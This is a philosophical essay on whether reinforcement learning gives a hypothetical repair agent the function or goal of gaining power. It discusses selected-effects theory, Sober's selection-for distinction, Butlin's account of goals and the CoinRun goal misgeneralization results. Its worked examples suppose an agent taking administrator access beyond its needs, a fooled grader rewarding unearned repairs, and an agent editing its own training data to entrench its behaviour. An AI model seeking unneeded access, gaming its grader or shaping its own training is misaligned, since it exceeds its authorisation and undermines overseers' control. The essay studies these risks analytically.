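The most obvious difference is that natural selection acts on populations, whereas the company trains one agent. One reply is to treat the agent's probabilities as population shares, which *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the population-policy equivalence. The competitors are then ways of starting a repair, and they compete because their probabilities must add up to 1. Actual uses can also be counted. The first 1,000 episodes contain about 100 uses of A and 900 of B, and the updates depend on how those uses turned out. Garson's theory requires a population, and this seems to be enough of one.

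Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't need a population. On his account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state tends to last about as long as the recent ones did. His model is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels that must spell a phrase. Spinning all the wheels once a second until they spell it would take about 10²⁵ years, but keeping each correct letter as it comes up cuts this to about ten minutes, using a single lock that is never copied. Arthur counts neural networks among his examples, but he acknowledges that others, including the philosopher Elliott Sober, define selection as requiring a population. This dispute doesn't matter for the repair agent if its competing behaviours already form a population.

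Nothing in the repair agent's training has offspring either. Garson's extension of the theory from reproduction to retention covers this, but some writers who describe learning in evolutionary terms also require replication. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, hold that Darwinian selection can operate within one lifetime. The immune system, for example, learns to recognise new invaders by selecting among semi-randomly recombined stretches of DNA. But their criteria include replication with variation. Calling each use of A a copy of earlier ones would stretch the word, since the weights produce every use and no use of A produces the next. Someone who insists on replication should therefore deny that the repair agent's training is selection, and would need another reason to say that A has a function.

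Training also differs from natural selection in how new variants arise. Mutations are random with respect to what an organism needs, whereas training moves the weights in the direction that improves the score. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this the crucial disanalogy. They ask whether a language model's internal states can represent the world, which on some theories depends on the states having functions. They argue that the disanalogy makes no difference to such theories, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

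That reply is not quite enough, because a process can be directed at a goal without involving selection. Suppose an engineer works out the ideal weights on paper and types them in. This process is fully directed and has a clear goal, but no behaviour has prevailed over any other. The result gets any functions it has from the engineer. If training were like that, the selected-effects theory would not apply to it.

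Hamidi and Deacon report a distinction between "instructional" learning, which follows a gradient towards a known objective, and "selectional" learning, in which candidates exist before the problem does and experience filters them. At the level of the weights, gradient training is instructional. But the repair agent's actions are closer to the selectional kind. The agent tries A before anything in the training process marks A as better, and the direction in which the weights then change depends on which of A and B did better. This seems to be enough for the selected-effects theory, which requires only that A's success explains why A is now common. The variation doesn't have to be random.

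The last difference causes the most trouble in practice. The calculation gave the choice between A and B its own number, whereas a real update changes weights that also affect many other behaviours. Suppose that reinforcing A on faulty machines also makes the agent ask for wider access when someone tells it to summarise a document. Training has made the request more frequent, but no such request ever earned a reward. Similarly, in biology, one gene can affect several traits, and selection for one of them can make the others more common too. The theory can therefore accommodate shared weights, but the fact that a behaviour became more common during training doesn't show that its effects were the reason.

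### If training is only learning

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, offer a reply to anyone who still thinks these differences disqualify training as selection. Like Goldstein and Levinstein, they ask how a language model's internal states could be about things in the world, and they think the answer depends partly on history. They take it as widely accepted that these models undergo something like learning, but as less clear that they undergo the relevant kind of selection. They suggest that the models undergo such selection at least as much as other artifacts do, because people choose among designs when building them. They add that on some of the most prominent theories, including Shea's, learning may be enough without selection.

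The two suggestions have different implications for the repair agent. Selection by designers would favour whatever the designers noticed and liked, but perhaps nobody at the company noticed A. Learning from feedback doesn't have this limitation, because a fix strengthens A whether or not anyone notices A.

For the repair agent, then, it makes little difference whether training counts as selection or as learning. Either way, we need to know whether A would have become so common if access had not led to more fixes. The calculation shows that it would not be expected to, because the expected gradient is zero when success rates are equal. The distinction matters more for other training methods, because "learning" also covers copying, and a learner can copy a behaviour regardless of what the behaviour achieves.

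### What each stage of training retains

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. In the first, the model receives existing text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training process then adjusts the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a model given the opening of *Anna Karenina* as far as "unhappy in its own" learns to assign a high probability to "way".

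Goldstein and Levinstein regard this training as selection too, since it retains weight configurations that reduce prediction errors. It may even favour an ability to track the world, because some understanding of physics helps in predicting the words of a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly distinguish the model's immediate function, predicting tokens, from further functions it may acquire as a means to that. They suggest that a network trained on written records of the board game Othello may need to learn which moves are legal in order to predict the next token.

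At this stage, a model can learn to produce text about acquiring power without anyone rewarding a gain in power. Suppose the repair agent started as a language model trained on thousands of administrators' logs, many of which show someone taking administrator access before attempting a repair, and on novels in which a machine seizes control of a city. The model learned to produce both kinds of passage because they were in its training text. Its score for predicting a command in a log depended on whether that command came next, not on whether it gave anyone access. The city in the novel never existed, and the model would have earned the same score for predicting the seizure if the machine had been defeated on the next page. So although the model can now write, and perhaps carry out, the steps by which people acquire power, training retained those steps for matching the text rather than for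 gaining power.

People tend to write down and pass on commands that worked, so access may help explain why the command is common in the logs and, indirectly, why the model learned it. But this selection took place among the administrators. If taking access has the function of gaining power in that history, it has that function as a human practice. Training taught the model useful, useless and invented commands alike, according to how well each fitted the surrounding text.

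Preference training comes next in many systems. In the version that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, developers collect prompts that might draw out unwanted answers and have the model answer each one several times. People rank the answers according to norms such as honesty and harmlessness. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the model produces variants and feedback favours some over others, preference training resembles selection much more closely than next-token prediction does.

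Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can acquire the function of producing true statements in this way, because the ratings depend partly on the facts. But a rating of a text usually depends on what the text says, not on what would happen if someone acted on it. If the model writes "I would first obtain administrator access" and raters prefer that answer, training strengthens the answer even though the model has obtained no access. Such an answer has at most the function of winning approval. Influence over a rater would be an exception if it gave the model a broader ability to bring things about and that ability improved its ratings, but winning a single rating by flattery hardly does this.

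The repair agent example belongs to the stage of reinforcement learning on tasks. The agent acts on a machine, its action changes what it can do next, and its reward depends on the result. Of the stages so far, this is the one where gaining power most readily contributes to the agent's reward, and so to retaining the behaviour that produced the gain.

A single behaviour can pass through all these stages. The agent's initial 10% rate of taking access may have come from imitating administrators, and any earlier benefit to the agent from access does not explain those first uses of A. The rate then rose to nearly 100% because access led to fixes, so A acquired its selected function during that rise, even if the model had learned each command word for word from a log.

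Developers also choose among checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Suppose the company saves one checkpoint that takes A half the time and fixes 70% of faults, and a later one that takes A 99% of the time and fixes just under 90%. It deploys the later one because of its higher score. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (2026) would class this as static selection, which picks once from an existing population. In evolutionary selection, each generation reflects past selection and supplies the material for the next. Arthur similarly denies that a sieve performs cumulative selection, since it filters beads without producing new ones.

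A single choice can still satisfy the selected-effects theory, because the later checkpoint was chosen over a real alternative partly because of what A did. But the choice explains less than reinforcement does, since it explains why the company is using a model that takes access so often, not how the model came to do so. The choice also keeps the whole winning model, including its useless habits. It can also work against earlier training. If the company tests its checkpoints for unauthorised access and discards those that take it most often, it selects against the behaviour that reinforcement strengthened. If it then resumes training from the checkpoint it kept and repeats the test, the process becomes cumulative.

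Training can also retain a behaviour without rewarding it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, treats a system's motivations as products of selection on its behaviour. A comment under the post says that the model is meant to be more general than the assumption that reward shapes motivations, and mentions systems that generate their own training data. An agent with administrator access might alter the files engineers use to assemble the next round of training examples, so that more of the examples show it taking access. The gain in power would then help to preserve the behaviour directly, without any fix or reward in between.

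A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect a system's motivations. An agent that reasons about its own habits might stop taking access, or start taking it on machines unlike any in its training, for reasons that selection never favoured.

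## Finding what the behaviour was selected for

Taking administrator access earns the repair agent 0.4 more reward per attempt than using ordinary access, and training makes the action common because of that advantage. A selected-effects theorist also has to know which of the action's effects produced this advantage. When the agent takes administrator access, it obtains a credential, opens locked files, fixes faults and earns rewards. The claim that the action is *for* gaining power selects one part of this history.

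### Selection for and selection of

Elliott Sober introduced a distinction for such cases in 1984 and restated it in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober 2008). There is selection *of* a trait when individuals with it have higher average fitness than those without it. There is selection *for* the trait only when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

Sober illustrates this with a sorting toy. In a rough version by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, marbles pass through a filter with round holes. The round marbles all happen to be red and the square ones are some other colour, so only red marbles get through. This is selection of red marbles, but selection for being round, because the filter would have let a round green marble through and stopped a square red one.

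Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later argued, in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, that natural selection can't favour only one of two traits that always occur together. If every animal that pumps blood also makes thumping noises, both traits spread. They thought selection could be for the pumping only if a mind chose between the traits or there were a law about which traits selection favours, and they denied that nature contains such a mind or law. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that "selection for" describes a causal relation, and that biologists separate causes from correlates by experiment. Geneticists, for example, disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both. Biologists can also ask how an animal would fare if its heart thumped without pumping, or pumped in silence.

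Fodor granted that the structure of the filter determines what the toy sorts for, and Sober asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same. Sober's reply seems right, and it is easier to apply to training than to evolution, because in training the filter is a grader whose code the company can read and whose inputs it can change.

Sober also says that a trait is an adaptation for an effect only if the trait evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused that effect. The agent chooses between A and B at random in the same situation, so the 0.4 difference in average reward is a causal effect of A, as in a randomised trial. This establishes something like the first condition for A, but it is still open whether there was selection for A because it caused a particular effect.

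### The frog that snaps at flies

Some frogs flick out their tongues at almost anything that crosses their field of view at the right speed and distance. Suppose that where this reflex evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly, and flies were food. The reflex could be for catching flies, catching small dark things or getting food, and its history fits all three descriptions. The choice of description affects what counts as failure. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has failed to get food but has caught a small dark thing.

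Sober's method rules out being a fly as the relevant property, because it made no difference of its own. Flies with no nutritional value would have done the frog no good, and nourishing beetles would have served as well as flies. But the method leaves both darkness and food as candidates, because both made a difference. The frog wouldn't have snapped at pale food, and snapping at dark pellets wouldn't have fed it.

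Millikan gives priority to food, because the rest of the frog needs nourishment from the reflex. Neander replies that a trait can have a chain of functions, performing each one by means of the one before. The heart circulates blood by pumping, and it brings nutrients to cells by circulating blood. Similarly, the frog catches flies by catching small dark things, and it feeds itself by catching flies, so these descriptions no longer compete. When the question is what the frog's visual signal represents, Neander gives priority to the start of the chain, because detecting small dark moving things is the visual system's own contribution, while feeding the frog also takes a tongue and a stomach.

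On a stricter view, only the first link is a function and the later ones are benefits. The heart's function is then to pump, and circulation is a benefit of pumping. This makes it easy to say which part has failed. If a blocked artery stops the circulation, for example, the heart has not malfunctioned.

### From taking access to receiving reward

The repair agent's chain starts when A obtains a credential, a digital token that identifies the agent to the machine as an administrator. The credential gives the agent more options, the agent uses one of them to complete the repair, and it receives a reward for doing so. Each of these steps is an effect of A that helped cause training to strengthen A, so on Neander's view each can be a function of A. Neander was not writing about AI training, so applying her view here is an inference.

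An option that the agent never used can't have contributed to any reward. Administrator access would also let the agent delete customers' records, but if the agent never deleted any in training, gaining that ability is not A's function. A can have the function of gaining power only to the extent that the agent used a range of its new options over many episodes.

Receiving reward also fits the definition, but it is the least informative link. Calling it A's function doesn't distinguish A from any other behaviour that training reinforced, because training strengthens them all through reward, just as every biological adaptation contributes to survival or reproduction.

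Gaining power can be part of what a behaviour was selected for even if it was only a means to reward. Hearts were selected because pumping blood helped animals reproduce, and pumping is still their function. Likewise, if A led to reward by giving the agent more options, then gaining options is part of the explanation for why A was selected. Ruling out power would require evidence that A led to reward in a way that didn't depend on those options.

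The stricter view of functions is a bigger problem for the etiological proposal, because on that view A's only function is to obtain the credential. The proposal still works if it is reworded to require that gains in power helped cause training to strengthen A, which can be true whether or not we call those gains a function.

### Dividing the advantage

A route that bypasses the agent's options could run through A's log entry, which so far has been a by-product. Suppose the company's grader awards 1 for a fix but, through an oversight, adds 0.1 whenever the log contains an administrator entry. Suppose also that A now fixes 80% of faults and B still fixes 50%. A earns 0.9 on average and B earns 0.5, so A's advantage is still 0.4.

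The company can measure how much each effect contributes to this advantage by changing one thing at a time, as Sober's biologist does with the heart. It first keeps the protected files shut, so that access is useless for repairs, but A still produces the credential and the log entry. A then fixes 50% of faults and earns 0.6, so 0.3 of the advantage disappears. The company next restores the access and stops A from leaving a log entry. A then earns 0.8, so 0.1 of the advantage disappears.

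This division assumes that neither path affects how much the other contributes. A flat bonus guarantees that, but the assumption would fail if the grader gave no bonus and instead wrongly passed half of all failed repairs when it found an administrator entry. A would again earn 0.9, because the grader would pass half of the 20% of repairs that fail. If access became useless, however, half of all repairs would fail and the grader would pass half of those.

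| What the company changes | A's average reward with a flat bonus | A's average reward with a fooled grader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Access no longer helps repairs | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| A leaves no log entry | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the fooled grader, the separate losses are 0.15 and 0.10, which account for only 0.25 of the 0.4. The other 0.15 comes from episodes in which either path would have been enough, because access fixed the fault but the grader would have passed the attempt anyway. Sober notes that cases with more than one sufficient cause may be a problem for the simple idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. The company can detect the overlap by testing all four conditions, and should then report it separately instead of crediting it to one path.

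With the flat bonus, three quarters of the selection for A came from access and one quarter from the log entry. Both are selected effects, so the log entry is no longer a by-product. A would have become common even without useful access. Under the natural policy gradient, the log entry's advantage of 0.1 would have raised A from 10% to 90% of choices in about 44 units of training time instead of 11. An effect should therefore count as selected if it contributed to the advantage, even if the behaviour would have become common without it.

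The 0.3 is only an upper limit on power's contribution. It measures everything that access contributed to repairs, and the agent might have used its access to open the same file in every episode.

### A credential or power

In this training history, whenever A obtained the credential, it also widened the agent's options. An experimenter can stop a heart from pumping and leave the noise, but can't separate these two effects, because on these machines obtaining the credential is how the agent gains power. "Selected for obtaining this credential" and "selected for gaining power" therefore describe the same events, the second more generally.

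The generality of the description is not in itself a reason to doubt it. Sober points out that there can be selection for properties that organisms have in many different physical ways, such as producing equal numbers of sons and daughters. Similarly, an agent can gain power through a credential, a budget or an engineer's trust. But if there was selection for gaining power, then in cases where an agent gets a credential without wider options, or wider options without a credential, the advantage should go with the wider options.

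The company could arrange this with two new kinds of machine. On the first, the administrator credential gives no more than ordinary access. On the second, the agent can get the same wide permissions without the credential, by joining a maintenance group. If A has no advantage on the first kind, and joining the group has the full advantage on the second, then the credential mattered only for the permissions it gave.

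That still doesn't show that a wide *range* of options mattered, as power requires. In the earlier example of the grader that rewards only fixes, there might be five equally common kinds of fault, each requiring a different protected file. Having the right file raises the success rate from 50% to 90%. A narrow credential that opens one of the five files earns 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is only 0.08 more than B. Administrator access opens all five and earns 0.4 more than B. The difference of 0.32 comes from range. If the machines develop only one kind of fault, the matching narrow credential also earns 0.9, and range contributes nothing.

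What a behaviour was selected for also depends on the available alternatives. Suppose the agent can work out from the fault report which file it needs, and also earns 0.9 by requesting that file alone. Training would then not favour administrator access over just enough access, unless the agent sometimes requested the wrong file. In the original example, A competes only with B, so A's range can contribute to its success even though the agent needs only one file at a time.

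Selection for power can be real even if it depends on circumstances. Fodor doubted that there could be laws of selection, because no trait, such as being big, is better in general. Sober replies that such laws have to include the environment. For example, in a population that mates at random and in which sons and daughters require the same resources to rear, selection favours producing equal numbers of each over producing more daughters. A comparable generalisation for training might be that selection favours gaining power when tasks vary and the agent can't easily obtain exactly what each one needs.

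The choice between the two descriptions may still be partly conventional. One person might see five kinds of fault as a single pressure towards wide access, while another might see five pressures towards five files. Garson reports a related point from David Buller, that whether a trait is designed for an effect or merely has it as a function often depends on conventional decisions about how to divide up selection pressures. The rewards in the five-fault example don't depend on such a decision, so an engineer can report them under either description.

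### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) uses interventions of this kind to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the wrong way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this, it switches to choosing left. It also switches if the ice starts to send it the wrong way more than half the time.

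To represent this, the paper gives each ordinary variable a "mechanism" variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the ice. An agent values a variable for its own sake if its decision rule still responds to that variable's mechanism after an experimenter has cut the variable's effects on everything else. The response must also disappear when the decision itself has no effects. Getting the cheese passes this test. The mouse's position fails because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position was only instrumentally valuable.

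A trained policy with frozen weights usually isn't an agent under this definition. If the company swapped the effects of A and B after training, the repair agent would still choose A. Kenton and colleagues instead count the training process as an agent, because training under the new conditions would produce a different policy. The change has to be in place throughout training, because a change in one later episode comes too late for the process to adapt.

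The paper does not discuss a case like the repair agent, but its test is easy to apply. If only B gave administrator access, training would favour B. If access stopped helping with repairs, and the grader ignored the log, whether an action gave access would no longer affect training. Access is therefore instrumental, like the mouse's position, and reward is what training ultimately selects for.

A system can influence a variable in a goal-directed way even if the variable is instrumental. Kenton and colleagues consider a hypothetical system that recommends content to maximise predicted clicks. If engineers build the prediction from past data on users, the way recommendations change people's opinions affects the prediction and therefore the policy that training produces. They suggest that the system is then influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although earlier researchers had judged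 a similar design safe. By the same standard, the repair agent's training process influences the agent's access in a goal-directed way.

The method's result for what an agent values also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the variable the agent values, the method identifies its direct cause as the valued variable instead. For the repair agent, the method identifies reward if the model includes it, the fix if the model stops at fixes, and access if the model stops at access. "Reward was the real target" is therefore correct for a model that extends as far as reward, but access can still have a role earlier in the chain.

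This approach is a formal counterpart to selection for an effect, but it depends on what would happen under different conditions, whereas the selected-effects theory depends on what did happen. They give different results for an agent whose weights an engineer typed in by hand. If she would have typed in different weights had B given the access, the agent and its creator together meet the definition of an agent, but A still has no selected function. The proof that the approach finds the correct structure also assumes that agents choose optimally and never switch between equally good options without a reason. But real training can stop short of the best policy, and a useless habit can become common by chance.

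### CoinRun

CoinRun, a simple video game for testing trained agents, later became a standard example of training in which two descriptions of success always coincided. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

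In training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, just as roundness coincided with redness in the sorting toy. The selection was for reaching the coin, because reaching the end without a coin would have earned no reward. The agents got coins by moving right, and they kept moving right in new levels where this no longer led to coins, much as the frog snaps at a pellet. An observer who correctly identified what the behaviour was selected for would therefore have wrongly predicted that the agents would go to the coin in the new levels.

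Counting collected coins would hide some of this, since an agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, or *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that the trained agent ran straight past the coin.

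Even "reaching the end" was ambiguous. The agents of Langosco and colleagues had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the end wall, where the coin had always been, and a visible coin did not significantly change them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went through it every one of the 114 times it got there. The same history of rewards had trained the critic to respond to the wall and the actor to move in a particular direction.

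In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The training rewards were consistent with both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines". The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line lay in its way. Something other than the rewards must have made it favour colour over shape, such as how easily the network learns each.

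The closest parallel to taking administrator access is a maze of keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it got stuck trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they turned up more often than the reward. A key gives the agent a small amount of power, the ability to open a chest. Training selected key-collecting because it led to opened chests, and the habit continued when extra keys could open nothing. A repair agent might similarly take administrator access on a machine with no locked files.

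Small changes in training had large effects on these habits. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the agents much less likely to run past it. A separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level.

The same sensitivity complicates the proposed tests of the repair agent. If the company adds a few machines with useless credentials to the training mix to find out what A is for, it may produce an agent with a different habit. The company would learn more about the original training by holding the policy fixed and measuring the average reward of A and B on each kind of machine.

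## Deciding whether a function amounts to a goal

A heart has a function but no goals. So even if taking administrator access (action A) has the function of gaining power, concluding that the repair agent seeks power requires a further premise about when systems have goals.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for goals in the same histories of selection and learning that give rise to functions. He calls an activity norm-governed if there is some non-arbitrary standard by which it can go well or badly. A heart's pumping and an animal's search for food both have such a standard, unlike a glacier's movement, but only the animal is an agent. For Butlin, functions set standards for parts and traits, while goals set them for whole systems.

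### Dretske's bird

Butlin starts from the theory of the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird pecks at various things, including some red pellets, which taste good. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. In Butlin's summary, an output is an action for Dretske if it meets three conditions:

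- An internal state of the system correlates with a feature of the environment, as the visual state correlates with red pellets.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- The system learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

If the visual state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would not have benefited the bird, and the bird would not have learned to do so. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that it causes pecking because of what it represents.

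Dretske's learning requirement excludes thermostats, even though they too have an internal state that correlates with the temperature and switches on the heating. Daniel Dennett asked why learning should qualify when evolution and design do not. Butlin admits that a full answer would take more work, but he grants the requirement because his own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

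His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives an image and assigns a probability to each category, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the correct label more likely. Eventually some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training makes the pattern cause the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all of Dretske's conditions, but like the heart, it performs a function without pursuing a goal.

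The repair agent probably meets Dretske's conditions too. Some internal state correlates with fault reports, and training linked that state to A because fixes followed A. If AlexNet can meet these conditions without having a goal, meeting them doesn't show that the repair agent has one.

### Learning from later consequences

Butlin attributes the difference between AlexNet and an agent to the feedback they learn from. AlexNet's feedback specifies the correct answer for the image it has just received, and the network's answer doesn't affect which image comes next. He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level through reinforcement learning. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. This feedback doesn't specify which button was correct. Each press also affects what appears next, so a press that scores nothing may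 be the only way to reach the part of the game where points are available.

DQN learns to make such presses by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, the training process moves this estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive if the action turned out better than the old estimate, counting both the immediate reward and the later rewards expected from the new state.

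A variant of the repair agent shows how this passes credit back to earlier actions. The agent first requests administrator access, which earns no reward, then uses it to repair the machine, which earns 1 and ends the attempt. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update changes an estimate by half the error.

| Attempt | Error for requesting access | New estimate for requesting | Error for repairing | New estimate for repairing |
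|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first attempt, the estimate for the request does not rise, because the request leads to a state in which no action yet has a positive estimate. The reward then raises the estimate for repairing, and on the second attempt part of that increase passes back to the estimate for the request. Suppose the agent could instead close the report with a standard reply, which gives a reward of 0.2 at once and ends the attempt. The estimate for replying cannot rise above 0.2, so after two attempts the request already has the higher estimate, although no reward has directly followed it.

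Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, because the system produces the output for its contribution to performance over a whole episode. On his instrumental view, an entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions. First, it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of a process that includes learning. Second, that process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the process, and the process must function to promote a specific kind of feedback, such as reward, over episodes of interaction with an environment. Butlin intends his account to imply that all agents, and only agents, have goals in this sense.

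### Which systems qualify

The repair agent learned by a policy-gradient method, which need not store estimates of future reward. Butlin doesn't discuss such methods, but he does discuss Monte Carlo control, which records the total reward that follows each action over many episodes and then favours the actions with the best averages. Monte Carlo control doesn't require the system to represent which state an action leads to, but that state still influences learning because it affects how much reward follows. Butlin thinks this influence is enough for agency. Policy-gradient training on an episode's total reward is sensitive to later states in the same indirect way, so it should be enough too.

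Systems that solve multi-armed bandit problems generally do not qualify as having goals. Such a system repeatedly chooses among the same options and learns which one gives the most reward, but its choices never change the situation it faces next. The earlier calculation of one policy-gradient update modelled the repair agent this way, with a single choice between A and B followed by a reward. On Butlin's view, the agent in that calculation can have behaviours with functions, but it has no goals. The full repair agent is a stronger candidate for having goals, because taking A changes which files it can open, and it must also learn what to do with them.

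Butlin also excludes a system that works out the best policy from a model of the environment supplied by its programmers, because such a system plans without learning. The R-Max algorithm qualifies because it learns for itself what each action leads to, then looks several steps ahead and takes the action that begins the most rewarding sequence.

Engineers often stop training once a system performs well and deploy it with fixed weights. Butlin still counts the frozen system as an agent, because the right kind of learning explains its outputs. Kenton and colleagues' definition usually excludes it, because it can't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. On Butlin's account, a frozen repair agent whose actions began to have different effects would still have its goal but would pursue it badly, much as a damaged heart still has the function of pumping.

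The emphasis on history has a more awkward consequence for copies. Suppose the company records everything the repair agent does and uses supervised learning to train a second network to respond in exactly the same way. Butlin denies that the second network is an agent. A appears in the recordings because access was useful, but the copy would have learned A equally well if access had been useless. This difference doesn't help predict which machines the two systems will break into, since both will break into the same ones.

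Butlin's defence is that theories based on what happens inside a system at the moment of output have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, but they respond for very different reasons. This shows that history helps to explain behaviour, but it is less clear that the explanation has to refer to goals. Someone who uses "goal" mainly to predict what a system will do next has good reason to treat the repair agent and its copy alike.

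### Language models

In 2022, Butlin judged that language models trained only to predict text, such as GPT-3, are not agents. When such a model writes a long passage, it receives its own words back as input. But its outputs did not affect its inputs during training, so it could not learn to exploit that effect. Butlin noted that developers sometimes add reinforcement learning afterwards, but did not assess in detail whether the resulting models are agents.

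Butlin's criteria are easy to apply to many of the language models of 2025 and 2026, because developers often use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks such as coding. The model may run a command, read the result, choose the next command, and receive a reward if the finished program passes its tests. Its outputs change its later inputs, and the reward depends on the whole episode, so it appears to meet both conditions. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* similarly describes reinforcement learning as pushing a model away from predicting human text and towards behaving as a coherent agent.

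Training on ratings of single answers is harder to classify. If each word is an output, each output becomes part of the next input, the rating evaluates the whole sequence, and the model seems to have a goal. If the whole answer is one output, the task is closer to a bandit problem, in which outputs don't affect later inputs. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of a translation system, which favours counting the whole answer as one output, but he offers no general rule for dividing behaviour into outputs.

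Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as learning from consequences explains more of their outputs, and that some outputs of agents are not actions. If the repair agent's initial 10% rate of taking access came from imitating administrators' logs, its first uses of A were not actions in his sense. By the end of training, A's success explains most of how often the agent uses it, so those later uses count as actions.

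### Power as a means to reward

Butlin's account ties a system's goal to the kind of feedback that its learning process promotes, which in reinforcement learning is greater reward over episodes. This implies that the repair agent's goal is reward. A contributes to reward by gaining power, so gaining power may be one of A's functions if every link in a chain of effects can be a function, but it is not the agent's goal. Butlin doesn't discuss power, so this is an inference from his account. The conclusion would be different if the company had rewarded the agent for each permission it held, because the feedback would then have measured a form of power.

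On a machine with no locked files, A still widens the agent's options by letting it restart services or change settings, but it doesn't help with the repair. A therefore performs its function of gaining power without serving the agent's goal. If the agent's goal were power, the same action would serve it.

A defender of the etiological proposal could reply that people often seek things as means. A woman who saves money only to buy a house is still seeking money. But she connects the money with the house, and she would stop saving if someone gave her the house. The repair agent's history does not guarantee that it similarly connects access with reward. Its history supports the weaker claim that a system with a goal has a habit of gaining power, and that training retained this habit because the power served the goal.

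### Whether the agent pursues reward

It may seem odd to say that the repair agent has reward as its goal, since it might never act specifically to get reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should generally expect this. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not represent reward explicitly.

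In one example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the AI used to recognise the rubbish and pick it up, but doesn't create thoughts about the button. If the AI later discovers what the button does, its training so far won't have strengthened any tendency to act in order to get it pressed.

Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward needn't produce agents that pursue reward. His example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but didn't produce creatures that try to maximise it. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever goes along with it, such as reaching the only red object in a maze. In Sober's terms, that would be selection *of* agents that reach red objects, not selection *for* reaching them, because redness earned no reward. The argument doesn't depend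 on this wording, because if two agents always behave alike in training, their rewards can't favour the one that pursues reward over the one that pursues red objects.

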